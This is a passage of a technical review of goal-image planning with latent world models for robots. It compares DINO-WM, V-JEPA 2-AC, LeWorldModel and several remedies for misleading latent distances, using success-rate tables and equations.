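| World model | Maze | Two rooms | Arm | Push-T |
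|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| Same, with one DINOv2 vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Same, with an older image classifier as encoder | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |

DreamerV3 trained on the same recordings without its usual rewards, so this isn't a test of Dreamer as people normally use it. The second row is more informative because the model there uses the same pretrained network but summarizes the whole image in one vector, which loses much of the information about where things are.

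The V-JEPA 2 encoder has a billion parameters and learned from 22 million videos and images by predicting the latent features of missing parts. Assran and colleagues then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the arm's position but not its task or whether it succeeded. They tested the combined model on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded movements.

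| Task (success in %) | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15 / 0 | 65 / 25 |
| Carry a cup / a box | 15 / 70 | 75 / 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15 / 10 | 80 / 65 |

Each task had 20 trials per object, so small differences in success rate are weak evidence. The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it alone, but the difference was only three trials. Planning each movement with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many samples, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task using it.

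### Three photographs for one cup

For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the robot two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. The first showed the arm grasping the object, and the second showed the object near its destination. The planner used the first image as its target for 4 steps, the second for the next 10, and the final image for the last 4.

A single photograph would have misled a planner that looks only a short way ahead. The photograph shows the arm at the rack as well as the cup in it, so moving the empty gripper there immediately makes the camera image more like the photograph, while going back for the cup makes it less similar at first.

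Looking further ahead would help if the predictions stayed accurate. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, prove a bound on the error after $H$ steps:

$$\epsilon_H \le \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two states in one step. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $\Lambda = 1.5$, the error can reach 0.25 after two steps and 2.1 after six. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. Intermediate photographs keep each search short, but someone has to take them, put them in order and decide when to switch from one to the next.

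Assran and colleagues also report that camera position matters. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. They tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments. Terver and colleagues saw a related fault when they tested their own model, trained on videos of real arms, in a simulated kitchen. It consistently predicted that the arm would end up to the left of its actual position.

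### What freezing the encoder costs

A frozen encoder always maps the same photograph to the same vector, so the quarter turn that made a cleared table score like a table with cups can't happen during use. Engineers can also retrain the predictor without changing the goal vector. But the encoder can still give the same kitchen a different vector if the camera moves or the light changes.

The encoder's original training also determines which differences count as large, and that training took place before any task involving cups was specified. Accurate prediction doesn't correct this. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that two equally accurate models can differ on which of two goals is nearer.

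Suppose the owner took the photograph in the evening, and it is now morning. The cup covers two of DINOv2's 196 patches, so a cup in the wrong place changes four patches, two where it is and two where it should be. If each of those patches differs from the photograph by a squared distance of 1, the cup adds 4 to the cost. If the morning light adds a squared distance of 0.03 to every patch, it adds 5.9 to the cost. A robot with time either to move the cup or to lower the blind would reduce the cost more by lowering the blind.

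Small objects also cause trouble in practice. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a success rate of 4.8 percent for a planner with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Training a thin layer on top of the encoder to retain information about which action the robot had taken raised success to 16.3 percent. A model whose whole encoder was trained this way reached about 35 percent.

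### Encoders, distances and planners compared

Terver and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. They trained predictors on four frozen encoders of the same size, and the two DINO encoders led to better planning than the two V-JEPA encoders. They attribute the difference to DINO separating objects more sharply, so that a moving cup changes a few patches clearly instead of many slightly. The newer DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only on realistic images.

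The squared distance usually worked better than the absolute distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. With the paper's best model, the squared distance scored 79 percent in the two rooms and the absolute distance 47 percent. There were exceptions, such as DINO-WM on videos of a real robot arm.

LeCun's design favours planning by gradient descent, and Zhou and colleagues also expected it might be more efficient. On a simulated reaching task with DINO-WM, gradient descent succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the cross-entropy method. In the two-room environment it almost never succeeded, because the agent ran into the wall beside the door or got stuck at the edge of the image. The cross-entropy method did best overall. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports that a refined version of that method, using the same number of samples, raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to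 71 out of 96 episodes. The model and the distance measure were the same, so the search caused some of the original failures.

Other failures come from the model. In one simulated task, the arm had to pick an object out of a bin. Terver and colleagues decoded the predicted states of the chosen plan into images, which showed the arm lifting the object. When the simulator carried out the plan, the arm moved to the target without the object. This is the same kind of model exploitation as the fireball trick, except that the planner found the error by searching at decision time.

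They also found a mistake in the code behind the published V-JEPA 2-AC results. One training term was meant to teach the model to predict two steps ahead, but it compared the second prediction with the state after the first step, so the model learned to repeat its first prediction. Correcting this made the planned movements match recorded ones much more closely, so the published success rates on real robot arms may understate what the design can do. The faulty model's decoded predictions looked about as good as the corrected model's, so realistic predictions are weak evidence that a model is fit for planning.

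DINO-WM scored lower in Terver and colleagues' tests than in Zhou and colleagues' original ones, with 66 percent on Push-T instead of 90. Terver and colleagues' planner did not replan on Push-T, but that explains only part of the gap, since Zhou and colleagues had reached 86 percent without replanning.

### What one photograph leaves open

The owner's photograph shows a whole scene, but the owner may care about only a small part of it. Success in Push-T requires both the pusher and the block to match the goal image. In the 96 episodes from *Search or Scoring?*, DINO-WM with the ordinary cross-entropy method put the block in the right place 79 times, but put both the block and the pusher in the right place only 62 times. Half of the 34 failures would therefore count as successes for someone who cared only about the block. The image doesn't show which standard applies. A designer could add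 that information by giving more weight to the patches that show the cup.

A photograph also leaves out whatever the camera can't see, such as a cup that has rolled off the table. A world model with a memory might keep track of the fallen cup, but these planners compare the encodings of single images. Their objective is in effect defined over observations, so they can't use Hibbard's defence against the delusion box. If the robot could hold the owner's photograph in front of its camera, an accurate model would predict a distance to the goal close to zero.

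Both cost formulas depend only on the final predicted state. A plan that knocks a vase off a windowsill outside the goal image has no higher cost than one that leaves it standing. LeCun's guardrail costs would apply to every state along the way, but neither system has any. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) proposes training an extra network to predict physical variables from the latent state, so that a planner can check them against explicit rules, which someone still has to write.

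The exact scene may also be unreachable. Suppose the photograph shows four cups in the rack and one has since broken. The robot could leave a gap or fill it with a glass, and which result is closer to the goal depends on the encoder. The planner will still return a plan, because one of the samples always has the smallest distance, and the cost does not indicate when the robot should stop and ask. The experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the pusher could reach within 25 steps, and Terver and colleagues took many of their goals from recorded runs.

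### Driving toward a photograph of the future

A driving experiment in *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much the route matters. It used 12,146 recorded traffic scenes. In each, the goal was the image that the car's front camera recorded a few seconds later, about 20 metres further on. From a fixed list of typical driving paths, the planner chose the one whose predicted final state had the smallest squared distance to the encoded goal.

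DINO-WM planned fairly accurately in this setting but took more than a minute per scene. Zhu and colleagues added a trained layer that compresses the output of a frozen DINOv3 encoder, which made planning about a hundred times faster. The car ended up an average of 4.0 metres from the right position with 256 candidate paths and 2.8 metres with 8,192.

The benchmark score is a measure of driving quality multiplied by several safety terms. The planner with 8,192 paths scored 86.5 without the safety terms and 72.9 with them. Zhu and colleagues report both because, they say, this kind of planning doesn't explicitly optimize for safety. Their planning objective accounts for other cars and the edge of the road only as far as these appear in the final image.

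A car on a real road would also have no future image to use as a goal. The recorded image shows where a human driver went, which gives the planner a large advantage. Zhu and colleagues chose this setting to test the world model separately from any driving policy. A policy built on the same compressed features and trained to imitate human drivers scored 85.4 with the safety terms included, without seeing the future image. Human drivers avoid collisions on the way, so a policy that imitates them learns some of the collision avoidance that a goal image doesn't specify.

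### Familiar movements in unfamiliar combinations

DINO-WM generalizes to some new situations. It succeeded 82 percent of the time when Zhou and colleagues moved the wall and the door to positions absent from the training data, but only 34 percent of the time with blocks of new shapes.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests a less obvious kind of novelty, in which every position and movement is familiar from training but the combinations are rare. In recordings of Push-T, a pusher that is far from the block nearly always moves toward it. In the paper's variant, Avoid-T, the pusher must steer around the block.

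A model can do well on the recordings without learning what movements do. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, the recordings as a whole follow

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da,$$

where $T$ describes the real effect of each action. A model can learn $T^{\pi}$ and ignore the action. Suppose the expert moves left from a certain position in 95 of 100 recordings. A model that always predicts a move to the left is wrong only five times in the recordings, but it is wrong every time about a plan to move right. The planner then can't find the way to a goal on the right, however well the photograph expresses what the owner wants.

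Nam and colleagues built eight such variants from four standard tasks. They checked statistically that each variable stayed within its familiar range, then tested DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and other models trained only on the original tasks. Failures were widespread among both joint-embedding models and models that generate images. Predictors given the objects' true positions also did worse on the variants, so better encoders alone wouldn't solve the problem. The planner carried out 25 steps before taking a new observation, which is harsher than the usual early replanning, but the same rule applied to the original tasks.

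DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T rose from 8 percent with 200 recorded runs to 92 percent with 18,500. More recordings of experts pursuing the same goal would probably help less with Avoid-T, because the experts would still rarely move away from the block. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining their method with exploration. Plan2Explore's curiosity reward is one candidate, since it would favour those rare movements.

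## LeWorldModel: when latent distance to the goal misleads the planner

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 plan toward a goal image using encoders already trained on other data. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) instead trains an encoder and a predictor together from scratch, on recordings of the task itself. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its planner minimizes the squared distance to the goal embedding, as DINO-WM's does. The model is small enough to study on a laptop, and several groups have used it to find out when this objective fails.

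### A penalty against collapse

An encoder that learns only to make its outputs predictable can collapse, giving every image the same vector. Freezing a pretrained encoder avoids this. LeWorldModel instead adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

SIGReg measures how far the latent vectors in a training batch $Z$ are from a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. It's hard to test the shape of a 192-dimensional cloud directly, so SIGReg projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests each projection separately. If the projected values along one direction are $h_1, \dots, h_N$, the penalty for that direction is

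$$T = \int w(t)\, \Big| \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \Big|^2 dt,$$

where $w$ is a weighting function. The average in this formula describes the distribution of the projected values, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ describes a standard Gaussian. If every image had the same latent vector, the average would have an absolute value of 1 at every $t$, while the Gaussian term falls toward 0, so the penalty would be large. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a cloud whose projections are standard Gaussians in every direction is itself a standard Gaussian.

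In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task Push-T, with and without SIGReg. They then fitted linear probes, which predicted the block's state from weighted sums of the latent state's coordinates. The probes explained 95 percent of the variance in the block's state with SIGReg and none without it.

SIGReg also fixes the overall scale of the latent space, so the encoder can't double all its features. But neither term of the loss ties the distance between two latent vectors to the number of steps needed to get from one situation to the other.

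### Worst on the easiest task

Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel reached goals 25 steps away 96 percent of the time on Push-T, 86 percent on Reacher (a two-jointed arm), 74 percent on moving a cube with a robot arm, and 87 percent on TwoRoom, where a dot has to move from one room to another through a door. DINO-WM reached 92 percent on Push-T in their tests. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each image as one vector instead of a grid of patches.

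TwoRoom is the simplest of the four tasks, yet DINO-WM and another end-to-end model both beat LeWorldModel on it. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg has trouble spreading images over 192 dimensions when only the dot's two coordinates vary. But a linear probe recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latent states as accurately as from the other end-to-end model's, so they suspect the predictor or the planning procedure rather than information missing from the latent states.

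### Moving away can lower the cost

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. Its planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away.

Singh first checked the predictor by rolling it forward along recorded actions and comparing its errors with those of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The model's error was 9 percent of the baseline's after 25 steps, the planner's horizon, and 19 percent after 75 steps, so the predictions could have supported much longer plans.

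Next, Singh encoded images of the dot at recorded positions and compared latent distances with true distances for 7,140 pairs. This test involves no prediction or planning.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The overall correlation is 0.426. Latent distance rises quickly at first, levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, so the planner can reduce the latent distance by moving a dot that is far from its goal even farther away. The average falls by less than 4 percent, which by itself might only make the dot wander. But in 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started. The weights that Maes and colleagues released show the same pattern, with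 a correlation of 0.388 and a 14 percent success rate on distant goals.

The latent state nevertheless contains the dot's position. A linear probe fitted to 350 images explained 99 percent of the variance in position on 150 others, with an average error of 1.7 units.

A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the kitchen robot moves along a corridor with positions $x = 0, 1, \dots, 9$, its goal is at 0, and the encoder bends the corridor into a rising spiral:

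$$z(x) = \big(\cos(30^\circ x),\; \sin(30^\circ x),\; x/10\big).$$

A linear probe recovers the position exactly by multiplying the third coordinate by ten. The squared distance to the goal is $2 - 2\cos(30^\circ x) + x^2/100$, which is 4.22 at position 7, 3.64 at position 8 and 2.81 at position 9. A robot at position 8 that looks one step ahead therefore moves to 9, away from the goal. This happens because the first two coordinates dominate the distance, and they return toward their goal values near the far end of the corridor.

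### A less accurate distance that plans better

Singh kept the encoder, predictor and search unchanged and tried two other objectives. The first applies the linear probe to the predicted state and the goal embedding and measures the distance between the decoded positions. The second is a small neural network that estimates how many steps separate two latent states. It learned from pairs of frames in the same recording, labelled only with the number of frames between them.

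| Cost | Success on distant goals, reproduced weights (%) | Success on distant goals, released weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88 | 70 |
| Learned number of steps | 98 | 34 |

On the reproduced weights, the learned cost did best, even though its correlation with straight-line distance is 0.82, compared with 0.99 for distance between decoded positions. It did best because it reflects the wall between the rooms. Singh compared pairs of positions at similar straight-line distances, some in the same room and some in different rooms. The learned cost was on average 24 percent higher for pairs in different rooms. Squared latent distance was 4 percent lower for those pairs, and the wall has no effect on distance between decoded positions.

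Suppose the kitchen robot stands one metre from a long counter, and its goal is directly opposite, one metre beyond the counter. The nearest end of the counter is four metres to the robot's left. If the robot rolls one metre to the left, its straight-line distance to the goal grows from 2.0 to 2.2 metres, while the route around the counter shrinks from 8.2 to 7.3 metres. A planner that can't plan as far ahead as the end of the counter will reject this move if it minimizes straight-line distance, however accurately it measures that distance. It will accept the move if it minimizes the estimated number of steps remaining.

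The difference between 88 and 98 percent is only five episodes out of 50, so the measurements across the wall are better evidence for this explanation than the success rates. The recordings probably helped too, because Maes and colleagues generated their TwoRoom data with a dot that heads for the door and then for its target, so the number of frames between two images is usually close to the shortest possible. If the dot had wandered aimlessly, the same training labels would have overstated many distances.

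Straight-line distance also causes problems outside TwoRoom. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. In one test they replaced the world model with the simulator itself and scored plans by the true distances of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets, so no latent state or prediction error was involved. The planner looked five steps ahead. Success fell from 92 percent when the target was five steps away to 41 percent when it was twenty steps away, because the score penalizes a short plan that ends partway through a necessary detour.

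### Why the learned cost fails on the released weights

With the released weights, the planner reached 34 percent of distant goals using the learned cost and 70 percent using the simpler decoded-position cost. Singh attributes the learned cost's lower success rate to the network being trained on encoded images but applied to predicted states during planning. The same mismatch affects Dreamer's reward head. With the reproduced weights, the network's average error was 12.5 frames for encoded images and 12.9 for predicted states. With the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 frames for encoded images to 18.0 for predicted states.

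A linear probe is less sensitive to such errors. If the predicted state is $z + e$ instead of $z$, the probe $W$ decodes it as $Wz + We$, so the error shifts the decoded position by $We$ regardless of $z$. A neural network's output can change much more when $z + e$ lies outside its training data.

Singh therefore trained the network on predicted states as well. Its error on the released weights fell to 7.4 frames for encoded images and 8.2 for predicted states. Planning still succeeded only 34 percent of the time, so the average mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The predicted states in the new training data came from recorded actions, but the planner tries hundreds of other action sequences and keeps those with the lowest scores. The network may still be inaccurate on the states those sequences lead to.

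Singh tested four sets of weights in one environment, with one training run per set. Success on distant goals was higher for the sets whose latent distance ranked true distance more accurately. The two best sets also used a shorter history of frames and a different action format, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Singh adds that sets with more accurate one-step predictions succeeded less often. The published numbers don't quite fit that claim, because the released weights had a middling prediction error and the lowest success rate.

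### Distances along a chain of similar images

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, extended the diagnosis to all four LeWorldModel tasks. For TwoRoom, they mapped the cost by placing the dot at every possible position, encoding each resulting image and measuring the squared distance from its embedding to the goal embedding. The cost was low around the goal, but also in some regions far away. In three failed attempts that they examined, the dot got stuck in such regions, between 83 and 109 pixels from the goal along the shortest route. Within 12 pixels of one goal, the cost ranked positions well, but over the whole map it had a slightly negative correlation with the length of the shortest route to that goal.

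You and colleagues propose that the latent states lie near a curved surface, like the spiral in the corridor example, and that a planner should measure distance along that surface. Their method has three steps:

1. Encode 5,000 training images and join two of them with an edge if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the edge is the latent distance between them.
2. Compute the shortest path through this graph between every two images.
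3. Score a plan by attaching its predicted final state and the goal embedding to nearby images and adding up the path between them. If the two are already close neighbours, use the direct distance.

In the corridor, neighbouring positions are about 0.53 apart in latent space. The path to the goal is therefore 3.69 long from position 7, 4.22 from position 8 and 4.74 from position 9, so the robot at position 8 now moves the right way, towards position 7. In TwoRoom, no training image shows the dot inside the wall. As long as images from opposite sides of the wall aren't neighbours, a chain of similar images from one room to the other has to go through the door.

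At the farthest goals tested, the graph cost raised success from 27 to 95 percent on TwoRoom and from 81 to 100 percent on Reacher. The gains were smaller on tasks that involve contact with objects, where success rose from 35 to 51 percent on the cube and from 13 to 28 percent on Push-T. The start and goal images came from recordings used to train the world model, so the tests don't show how well the graph works for goals unlike any of its images.

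### Learning the cost from successful attempts

Encoders trained without SIGReg can have the same problem. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) maps the cost for two frozen, pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and the DINOv2 encoder that DINO-WM uses. In a two-room task and a U-shaped maze, both encoders sometimes gave a low cost to positions across a wall from the goal.

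Their remedy is an adapter $A$, a small network that transforms latent states before the planner compares them. The encoder and world model stay frozen. The planner first attempts goals from nearby starting points, where the original cost works well enough to succeed often. In a successful attempt, later images should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so training minimizes

$$\max\big\{0,\; m + c_A(\text{later}, g) - c_A(\text{earlier}, g)\big\},$$

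where $c_A$ is the squared distance to goal $g$ after the adapter, averaged over coordinates. The loss is zero once the later image has the lower cost by at least a margin $m$. The adapted cost then guides attempts from farther away, which provide new training data. Failed attempts also contribute some comparisons, based on how closely they approached successful routes.

On goals not used to train the adapter, success rose from 54 to 98 percent in the two-room task and from 82 to 96 percent in the maze. When the start and goal were in different rooms, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. The adapter also improved the cost's ranking of positions after the wall and door had moved, though Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't test planning in those layouts. The method requires a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded, and it needs starting points all around the goal. Covering two rooms in which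 only a ball's position varies took 6,121 attempts, and a task with many moving objects would need far more.

### Separating distance, prediction and search

A plan can get too good a score in two ways. Let $D(a)$ be the number of steps still needed after plan $a$, $z(a)$ the encoding of the image it really leads to, and $\hat z(a)$ the state that the model predicts. If the cost $C$ is meant to estimate the remaining steps, then

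$$C(\hat z(a)) = D(a) + \underbrace{\big[C(z(a)) - D(a)\big]}_{\text{wrong distance}} + \underbrace{\big[C(\hat z(a)) - C(z(a))\big]}_{\text{wrong prediction}}.$$

Search is a third source of trouble, because it favours overrated plans, for which either bracket is strongly negative.

Cost maps of real images isolate errors in the latent distance, because they involve neither prediction nor search. To measure how much each bracket matters for planning, You and colleagues ran every candidate plan in the simulator and encoded the real outcome, which makes the second bracket zero. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the farthest goals in each task, over 100 start-goal pairs.

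| Task | Squared distance, learned predictor | Squared distance, simulator | Graph cost, learned predictor | Graph cost, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Push-T | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

Comparing the two simulator columns isolates the effect of the distance. On TwoRoom, perfect predictions didn't improve planning with the squared distance, while planning with the graph cost solved every case. Comparing the two graph-cost columns isolates prediction error, which accounts for the remaining six failures on TwoRoom and for 24 percentage points on the cube. Most of the Push-T failures remain even with the graph cost and perfect predictions. You et al. suspect contact is the difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, but the image looks almost the same as one of the gripper holding the cube, so the two may be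 neighbours in the graph.

With the squared distance as the objective and the predictor unchanged, giving the cross-entropy method four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points, so too little search wasn't the main problem. You et al. also tested whether the graph helps only by penalizing predicted states that are far from any training image, which a search might otherwise exploit. They kept that penalty but used straight-line distances between the images in the graph. On the farthest TwoRoom goals, this version succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the full method and 27 percent for the squared distance. Discouraging unfamiliar predictions may therefore explain a small part of the gain on these goals.

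### LEAP: changing where the search looks

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) attributes more of the problem to the search. It traces the cross-entropy method on one Push-T problem in which an expert's actions had a latent cost of 4.75. The search lowered the cost to 4.40, but its actions became less and less like the expert's, and the largest was 2.3 times as big as the expert's largest. This is consistent with model exploitation, but the evidence is a comparison of actions, and an unusual plan can still work. Determining which bracket the search had exploited would require carrying out the plan and encoding the real outcome.

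Their planner, LEAP, changes both the search and the cost. A network trained on recorded behaviour proposes a plan, gradient descent refines it through the frozen LeWorldModel, and a final step brings any oversized action back within the allowed range. The cost adds a second term to the squared distance between the predicted final state $\hat z_H$ and the goal embedding $z_g$:

$$E(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2 + 10\, E_{\text{state}}(a).$$

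The term $E_{\text{state}}$ decodes the last two predicted states into physical quantities, such as positions and angles, and compares them with their values at the goal. A plan now has to match the goal in these quantities as well as in latent space.

Across the four LeWorldModel tasks, with goals 25 steps away, LEAP succeeded in 94.8 percent of trials and the cross-entropy method in 77.5 percent. In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 77.0 percent, LEAP's search with only the latent distance in 91.0 percent, and full LEAP in 96.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the search, but this doesn't show whether the new search avoids overrated plans or finds good ones more easily. Using only the decoded state gave 96 percent success on TwoRoom but only 34 percent on Push-T, so Singh's success with decoded positions may not carry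 over to tasks with more complicated states.

LEAP's result is consistent with the evidence that latent distance is the main problem for distant goals. At 25 steps, a single plan can reach the goal, and the latent distance is more often reliable. Fu and colleagues tested a related search that also starts from learned proposals, on goals 100 steps away in four manipulation tasks. Their model, LeWAM, still minimizes latent distance, and it averaged 46.2 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. But they also trained LeWAM's encoder differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the search.

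### What each remedy needs

Singh, You and colleagues, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos agree that latent distance is useful near the goal but misleading farther away, and that the latent states contain enough information for a better cost function. Alrasheed and colleagues also blame the cost function, but they address the problem by bringing the target closer. With a five-step plan and a distant goal image, their learned model succeeded in 30 percent of episodes. Thirty-step plans raised this to 52 percent, and subgoals five steps ahead raised it to 76 percent. Pham and Bera keep the latent distance and add a check on it.

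Every remedy except longer plans relies on something beyond the goal image:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Decoded positions (Singh) | Known positions for a few hundred images |
| Learned number of steps (Singh) | Recordings with their frames in order |
| Graph of similar images (You and colleagues) | Training images, in any order |
| Adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | New attempts and a signal of success |
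| Decoded state as a second term (Pham and Bera) | Physical measurements for 9,000 images and for the goal |
| Nearby subgoals (Alrasheed and colleagues) | An expert demonstration of the same episode |

The graph needs the least, but its distances are the same in both directions. A kitchen robot can knock a vase off a windowsill in one step but can't put it back together, however many steps it takes. A cost learned from the order of frames could represent that difference, but Singh's network doesn't because it averages over both orders.

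All these costs also depend on the latent state being precise enough, and Hara and Suzuki (2026) found in *Supervise What Decides Success* that it sometimes isn't. In a cube-stacking task, the robot's hand had to end within 2 centimetres of its goal position, but a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent states typically missed the hand's position by 3.2 centimetres. They added a training loss to keep the positions that define success readable from the latent states, and planned with the ordinary squared distance. Success rose from 30 to about 35 percent on stacking, and by three to four percentage points on Push-T and the cube task. Hara and Suzuki left out tasks with walls, where Singh and You and colleagues found that the latent distance was wrong even though the dot's position was easy to read.
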